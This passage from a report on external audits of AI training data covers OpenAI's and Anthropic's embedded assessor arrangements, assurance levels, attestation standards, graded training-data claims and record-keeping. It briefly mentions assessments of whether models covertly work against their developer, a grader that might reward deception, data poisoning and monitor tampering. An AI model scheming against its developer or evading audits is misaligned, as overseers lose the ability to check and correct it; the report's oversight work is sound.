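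A smaller review from May is closer to the work of a data auditor. Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), which had also received non-public material, found that Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only on the basis of other evidence, and called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. An auditor with the individual answers can easily find a miscount like this, which the published total alone would not reveal. The same is true of errors in a developer's count of documents or wrong labels.

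### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of the first three agreements, and Transluce published its own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Material it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether training encouraged this | Selected models and checkpoints, "relevant training data", records of changes to training |
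| Goodfire | A training run, to monitor it and find faults | The model's internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts from training and testing |

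Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and intends to return in 2027 for a fuller assessment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

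OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious fault in the training of an internal model, it would report the fault to the committee but could not make it public.

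Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that the information is true. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a filter failed to run on one batch of documents, Apollo Research would need the logs or OpenAI's attestation before it could report the failure. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

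These terms are still more open than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and made the contract's terms confidential. At the time, OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined.

Critics compared the new terms with Altman's promise instead. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors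 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The missing messages would matter even more in an audit of training data. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, the files did not show why the company had deleted its pirated books, and the plaintiffs fought for months over messages that might show the reason.

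### How much training data they can see

OpenAI includes "training and evaluation data" among the resources assessors may receive, but only as each assessment requires. Most of what the four organisations have been promised comes from the later stages of training. For example, METR can sample attempts at tasks from the data used in reinforcement learning.

Neither arrangement guarantees access to the pretraining corpus. OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards as the subject of these first assessments, and Apollo Research can expect only data relevant to its questions about subversion, so it is unlikely to receive pretraining text such as novels. At Anthropic, METR's access is defined by comparison with that of the risk assessment teams, so METR can search the corpus only if those teams can.

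METR's two Anthropic reports from November cover the speed of research and the risks of automating it. Apollo Research has promised a report on training incentives, which is more likely to include findings about data, such as a grader that rewards deception. Goodfire might also trace unwanted behaviour to particular training examples, as it did with Olmo 3's preference data. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but the company will publish some of what it learns.

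An assessor could also check mistakes that a company has already admitted, such as the reworded AIME questions that Anthropic found in its own training data. With access to that data, the assessor could count the copies and look for other tests that had leaked in the same way.

This would fit the method that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes for safety, in which the developer makes specific claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The basic procedure would be the same, but the companies would need to change the scope of the access they have granted.

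### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor may see and what it has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each including the access that lower levels allow.

| Level | Evidence about training | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's attestations about its training processes | Differences between documents and practice, and any intentional concealment |
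| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, subsets of the training data, records of computing use | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, collusion or compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Logs that reveal tampering, checks of the chips themselves, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

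A developer might claim that it removed every document containing a certain benchmark's questions. At AAL-1, the developer signs a statement to that effect, and the auditor checks that the developer's documents do not contradict it. At AAL-2, the auditor can search some of the data and check the logs to see whether the filter ran. Finding none of the questions in that subset is weak evidence about the rest of the corpus unless the subset is representative, which auditors at this level have to assume.

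At AAL-3, the auditor can search all the data and use the cryptographic records to check that the developer trained on that data. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must expect active deception, such as when rival governments check each other's compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. All of these costs are small compared with the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay over its pirated books.

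Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closest to AAL-1 in length, though its access to training transcripts goes beyond what that level requires. Apollo Research's four months, which included some training data and interviews, are closer to AAL-2. None of the OpenAI pilots gives the assessor the authority AAL-3 requires to examine any system or decision.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic for training data. An AAL-3 auditor is allowed to see the data, so it doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, but it does need a reliable way to confirm that the model was trained on those files. Choi and colleagues tested such methods, as did Gensyn, but only on models far smaller than frontier ones.

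The proposal also covers only four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. It does not cover whether a company paid for the books in its training data. A developer could therefore pass a demanding safety audit without the auditor checking its claims about licences, unless the auditor's brief included them.

Audits of training data should stay valid longer than audits of behaviour. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the system changes, because a new setting can make a safety test out of date within days. The data a finished model learned from does not change, so only further training would require a new check.

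### Independence, secrecy and too few auditors

The arrangements at both companies are voluntary. Both pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR has only an agreement with Anthropic, whereas an FDA inspector has a legal right to a clinical trial's records.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No," partly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

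METR's later reports weaken the charge that it cannot criticise Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A stronger objection is that an assessor who needs the company's permission for access may hesitate to publish more serious criticism. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about money. An auditor may believe that future work depends on the result even if the current fee does not.

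Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He welcomes the extra research but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Secrecy is partly justified. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and details of a data mixture could also help them. But outsiders then have to trust the auditor's judgement, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A data auditor could reduce this problem by reporting simple results, such as the number of documents searched and the number of matches, which reveal little about how to build a model.

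The companies also want time to respond. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a period to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw. With training data, a company could use the time to delete the offending files, but the model would already have learned from them. The auditor's report should therefore describe the corpus as the auditor first found it.

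Critics of Anthropic's arrangement want stronger government regulation. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors under public supervision. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy, and protect auditors from legal action if they act in good faith.

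At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This rule would be useful for checking claims that a company did not use certain data, because withholding a single dataset can make a search worthless.

It is less clear who would do the work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and suggest drawing on accounting firms, law firms and security testers as well as AI specialists. Some co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But they also know from experience how little access evaluators usually get.

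A developer could make some improvements without bringing in auditors, such as fixing the ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions that often kept readers from verifying the claims in Chaudhury's study.

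## Clinical trials and training data compared, and the claims a lab could attest to

The precision of a claim about training data depends on the records behind it. Clinical trials are a useful comparison because American law has long specified which records drug companies and doctors must keep.

### Trials and training data, point by point

| | Clinical trial in the United States | Training data for an AI model |
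|---|---|---|
| Original record | Notes a doctor makes when examining the patient | For most web text, only the page as a crawler copied it |
| Named person responsible | A clinical investigator at each site | Usually nobody, except for labels from identifiable raters |
| Time stamps | Software logs every entry and change, with a name | Crawl dates and training logs, if the developer keeps them |
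| Retained samples | Reserve samples of drugs, and sometimes stored blood | Exact copies of files, but no general duty to keep them |
| Plan fixed in advance | A protocol, with a record of departures from it | No required plan, and the data mixture changes as the developer tests it |
| Legal right of entry | The FDA may inspect sites, records and computer systems | The EU's AI Office can demand information; other outsiders mostly need a lawsuit or the company's permission |
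| Penalties | Warning letters, disqualified investigators, rejected data | EU fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; copyright damages |
| Effect of excluding bad data | Analysts repeat a calculation without it | The developer has to train the model again |

### Where AI is worse placed

Every trial site has an investigator who is responsible for its data. Under FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators*, patients may receive an experimental drug only under the supervision of the investigator or a colleague who reports to the investigator. The investigator must also keep a case history of each patient that includes all observations relevant to the trial. For serious violations, FDA can disqualify an investigator, which cuts off the investigator's access to experimental drugs. FDA guidance on inspections mentions a notice that offers the investigator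 a hearing.

A web page rarely has anyone in this position. If a page gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, its writer may be anonymous and may have copied the year from another page. An auditor can confirm that the corpus reproduces the page accurately, but has no equivalent of a patient's chart to check the year against.

Paid labelling is an exception, because a developer could apply the ALCOA rules to labels almost unchanged. When a rater compares two answers, the developer's software can store the rater's ID, the time, both answers and the version of the instructions, so an identifiable person makes the record at the moment of the judgement.

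Removing bad data is also much harder in AI. When the FDA reran the ARISTOTLE analysis without the suspect sites, it only had to repeat a calculation on a table of patients. To test three suspect sources this way, Ai2 would have to train the larger Olmo 3 model three more times, at roughly a million processor-hours each, or accept the rougher answer from unlearning. Leaked test questions are easier to handle, because the developer can drop them from the test and recalculate the score.

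### Where AI is better placed

A corpus can be searched in full and is easier to preserve than physical samples. Researchers who compare a generic drug with the original must keep reserve samples of both for five years so that the FDA can test them. The FDA's *Retention Samples* lists missing samples among the most common findings in inspections of these studies.

At about four bytes per token, Olmo 3's pretraining mix takes up 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A single processor core that hashes 500 megabytes per second would process all of it in about 13 hours. Unlike a blood sample, a copy of the data isn't used up by testing.

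A clinical trial's protocol specifies the main outcome before anyone has seen the data, so that the company can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. Developers should likewise decide in advance how similar a document must be to a protected book to count as a copy, because a developer that looks at the matches first can choose a threshold that produces none. They do have good reasons to change the data mixture as they learn what works.

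A hash can show that such rules were set by a certain date, but only if an outsider had the hash by then. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of how startups' websites treat AI crawlers, discloses this weakness in its own method. The researchers recorded a hash of their method on October 6, before they fetched any data, but they kept it in their own repository, and it came from a draft that outsiders cannot check. By the time they saved a version that outsiders can verify, they had already fetched three sites in a pilot. They report that none of the locked rules changed after that. A lab with money at stake should send its hash to a regulator or a public time-stamping service on the first day.

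### What an attestation is

In professional assurance, a company makes a statement, and an independent practitioner, usually from an accounting firm, collects evidence and signs a report on whether the statement is right. The international standard for most subjects other than past financial statements is ISAE 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and reprinted in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015). Sustainability reports move to a separate standard from December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), but ISAE 3000 could still cover a subject like training data.

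Suppose a lab states that between 2% and 4% of its preference labels are wrong. The practitioner first needs criteria, or rules for measuring the error rate. These must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. For example, a label might count as wrong if two out of three qualified reviewers reject it after reading the original instructions. "High-quality labels" would fail as a criterion because two competent auditors could examine the same labels and reach opposite conclusions.

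The practitioner then needs enough good evidence, and has to consider evidence both for and against the statement. The company must confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The practitioner has to compare this confirmation with other evidence and consider whether the people who signed it know the subject.

If the company's restrictions would clearly prevent any conclusion, the practitioner must normally refuse the job. If the practitioner later finds that important evidence is missing, they must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. A lab that withheld a dataset therefore couldn't get a clean report on a claim that its training data doesn't contain a particular book.

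A practitioner can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the error rate is between 2% and 4%". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything suggested that the statement was materially wrong. The report must warn readers that limited assurance is substantially weaker.

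To give limited assurance on a claim about a filter, an auditor might interview engineers and look for gaps in the logs. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also study the company's internal controls and test whether they worked before relying on them. Neither level provides certainty. A single report can give different levels for different claims, which suits training data well. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, apply to whole audits.

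The practitioner must sign and date the report. ISAE 3000 does not set damages for a false one, so national law and the contract determine who can sue whom. An accounting firm also risks its reputation and its licence. If it brings in specialists, it remains fully responsible for the conclusion and must check their competence and any financial or personal ties to the company. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for assurance work that begins on or after December 15. These rules would matter a lot here, since few accountants know how to search trillions of tokens, and many people with that skill have worked for AI companies.

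The American standards also allow an examination in which the company makes no written statement of its own. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) explains that many companies lack the expertise to measure new and complex subjects themselves. AI labs, by contrast, know their data far better than any auditor does. A written statement also gives readers an exact sentence to hold the lab to.

### Eight claims, graded

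*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments. Claims about training data can meet this definition but still leave very different amounts of doubt.

In the table, "reasonable" means that an auditor with the listed access could probably give a positive opinion using current methods. "Limited" means that the auditor could say only that they had found nothing suspicious. These grades are estimates based on how well each method has worked so far, often on small models or public data. H stands for the hash of the final training files.

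| Wording | Evidence | Access | Remaining doubt | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The files with hash H existed on March 1, 2027." | A hash that an outsider has held since that date | The files, for one recalculation | Whether anyone trained on them | Reasonable |
| "Our contract with publisher P allowed us to train on these books." | The contract, payments and P's confirmation | Contracts and files | Whether P owned all the rights | Reasonable |
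| "Our listed crawlers fetched no page that robots.txt closed to them at the time." | Crawl logs, saved robots.txt files, websites' own logs | Crawl records | Unlisted crawlers, and copies from other sites | Reasonable |
| "No document in H shares 50 consecutive words with a book on list B, or 15 with a test question on list Q." | A search of every document, tested with planted passages | The whole corpus | Paraphrases, translations and model-written text | Reasonable |
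| "Version 3 of our filter checked every document before it entered H." | Code, totals, rejected documents and a partial rerun | Data from before and after filtering | Bad documents that the filter misses | Reasonable |
| "Between 2% and 4% of the labels in H are wrong by definition D." | Expert review of a random sample | Labels, instructions and votes | Reviewers' mistakes, and worse error rates in subgroups | Reasonable |
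| "H contains no conversations from users who opted out." | Records of data transfers, and planted conversations | Product and training systems | Summaries, and conversations that users posted online | Limited |
| "We trained model W on H and nothing else." | A training transcript, replayed segments, storage and computing logs | Corpus, weights, code and suitable hardware | Small additions, and the data behind earlier models | Limited at best |

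The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to review dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers. But a supplier may have collected material it had no right to sell. Akgül and colleagues cite research by the Data Provenance Initiative that found licensing and attribution problems in many widely used datasets. An auditor should therefore pick some works at random and ask their authors or publishers whether they granted the rights.

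**Opt-outs.** A lab that claims to have obeyed opt-outs has to give a date, because website owners change their minds. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of large web datasets that found almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens, and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains. A crawler could have legitimately copied a page in 2022 that its owner has since closed to AI.

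The developers of the Swiss Apertus models honoured the later choice. According to *Apertus* (2025), they checked robots.txt files as of January 2025 and removed blocked sites from their entire 2013–2024 collection. They treated a site as usable if its robots.txt file was unavailable.

Logs need careful reading too, because any program can use the name GPTBot, which belongs to OpenAI's training crawler. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study that found the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected robots.txt. It also notes that a site may block GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using the chatbot. Text from those pages can then end up in conversations that OpenAI may train on.

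A lab could attest that certain works are absent from its training data. Without access to the corpus, most tests can only fail to detect a text. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that gives positive evidence that a model did not train on a set of documents. The test takes a reference model from before the documents were published and ranks the documents by how badly each model predicts them. Two models that never trained on the documents tend to give similar rankings, and training on them changes the ranking. For a set of arXiv papers, the correlation with a reference model's ranking was 0.82 for a small model, and 0.45 after that model had trained on the papers.

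To run the test, the researchers train a copy of the reference model on the documents while teaching it to imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's, they conclude that the suspect model did not train on the documents.

Across eight datasets that the suspect model had trained on, the test never wrongly cleared the model when the reference models had about 1 billion parameters, but it did so for six of the eight when they were much smaller. The suspect model had only 410 million parameters, and nobody knows how good the reference models would need to be to test a frontier model. The test also assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it, so it can't settle a dispute over a few documents in a larger collection.

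**Filters.** The number of documents entering each step should equal the number kept plus the number rejected, so Olmo 3's records should account for all of the roughly 214 billion documents its filters rejected. The auditor must also look for sources that skipped the filters. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging every waiver or exception for a data source.

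An auditor could test whether a company keeps opted-out conversations out of its training data by opening ordinary accounts, opting out, and holding conversations that contain random phrases. If a later search of the corpus finds none of 3,000 such conversations, the rule of three puts the share of opted-out conversations in the corpus below 0.1%. For a company with 100 million opted-out conversations, that could still mean up to 100,000 were included. The auditor also needs accounts that allow training. If none of their conversations appear either, the company may have used very few conversations of any kind, and the test would be weak evidence that opting out works. The company must not be able to recognise the auditor's accounts.

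The **nothing else** claim is the only one in the table that rules out other data for a particular model. The others concern files or how the company collected them. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines have auditors compare a company's list of models with its training logs and deployment systems to find any missing from the list. An auditor could do the same with datasets by checking which files each training job had read.

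*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a more formal ledger. The ledger begins with a hash of the list of document IDs and another of the starting weights. After each step or checkpoint, the developer adds the IDs of the documents used and a hash of the new weights. The auditor checks that the chain is unbroken and ends at the finished model. But none of the four proposed checks repeats any training, so a developer could invent a consistent ledger that ends with the right weights. To detect this, the auditor would still have to retrain some segments.

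The signed records of Liu and Sharma include such replays, but they begin with a given set of starting weights. If those weights come from an earlier model, the records don't cover the data used to train it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes another approach, ZkAudit, which lets auditors ask questions about data they never see. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the committed data, such as the number of matches for a book. Proofs of training are still far too slow for frontier models, so readers of this claim would have to rely heavily on the company's signature.

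### Two claims rewritten

"No copyrighted data" is a bad claim because copyright protects almost any original text as soon as someone writes it down. Licensed books are copyrighted too. A lab could instead write:

> On March 1, 2027, we fixed the training files for model W with hash H. An auditor searched all of them for the 10,000 books on list B, ignoring capitals, punctuation and line breaks. No document shared 50 consecutive words with any of the books, apart from the quotations on list Q and the books we licensed.

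Publishers would have to supply the text of the books. If scanning garbles one word in 50, a 50-word passage survives intact about 36% of the time, so the search would still find a whole scanned book but might miss a short excerpt. The list of quotations is necessary because a novel may quote a poem or a speech that thousands of websites also reproduce.

"No poisoned data" is worse, because nobody can recognise every document that might implant an unwanted behaviour. A checkable version describes a screening test and how well it works:

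> Before training, we ran version 4 of our screening program on every document we had collected and removed everything it flagged. The remaining files have hash H. In a separate test, an auditor hid 1,000 poisoned documents, of the five types on list T, in a copy of the collection. The program flagged 950 of them.

If an attacker had used 250 documents of these types, about 12 would probably have got through. The attack in the experiment by Anthropic and its partners was unreliable even with 100. But the result doesn't cover types of poisoning not on the list, such as ordinary numbers that pass traits from one model to another.

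Both statements should apply to one exact model. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signing each claim together with a hash of the model it describes, so that nobody can reuse the claim for another version. They have not yet tested their system. A valid signature would show who made the claim and which model it concerns, but not whether the claim is true.

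### Records from the first day of collection

A lab can't recreate most of this evidence later. A website's robots.txt file from last year may be gone, and an employee may not remember where a folder of books came from. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* sets a minimum for pretraining that includes sources, collection methods, licences, filtering rules and dataset versions. Tan and colleagues add details of the code, software, hardware and random seeds. To support the claims in the table, a lab would need to keep:

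- for each page crawled, its address, the time, the crawler's name, a hash of the page and the robots.txt file in force
- for each purchase, licence or download, the contract or receipt, the origin of the files, their hashes and the employee who obtained them
- for each filter, the code, settings, totals and hashes of rejected documents, with a random sample of their full text
- for each duplicate removed, its address and the document that replaced it
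- for each model-written item, the model, the instructions and any source text
- for each human label, the rater's ID, the time, the instructions and the individual votes
- for each automatic grade, the grader's code and the attempt it scored
- for each training run, the starting weights, the order of the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints
- for each exception or deletion, the date, the reason and the person who approved it

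Storing a 32-byte hash of every document that Olmo 3's filters rejected would take only about 7 terabytes. The lab could also combine each day's records into a single hash and send it to an outsider. Employees could still enter false records, but they couldn't change them later without anyone noticing.

The lab also needs a rule for how long to keep everything. Drug sponsors must keep their records for two years after approval, according to FindLaw's *§ 21.312.57 Recordkeeping and record retention*, and Penn State gives the same period for investigators. Two years would be too short for AI. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and deleted the pirated book datasets behind it in mid-2022, so a two-year period starting at GPT-3's release would have ended at about the same time. The period should start when the lab withdraws the last model trained on the data.

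Some material must be deleted sooner, such as abuse images or personal information that the law requires the lab to erase. The lab can keep a record of the deletion and, where the law allows, a hash of the file. If another copy turns up, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that it matches the deleted file.
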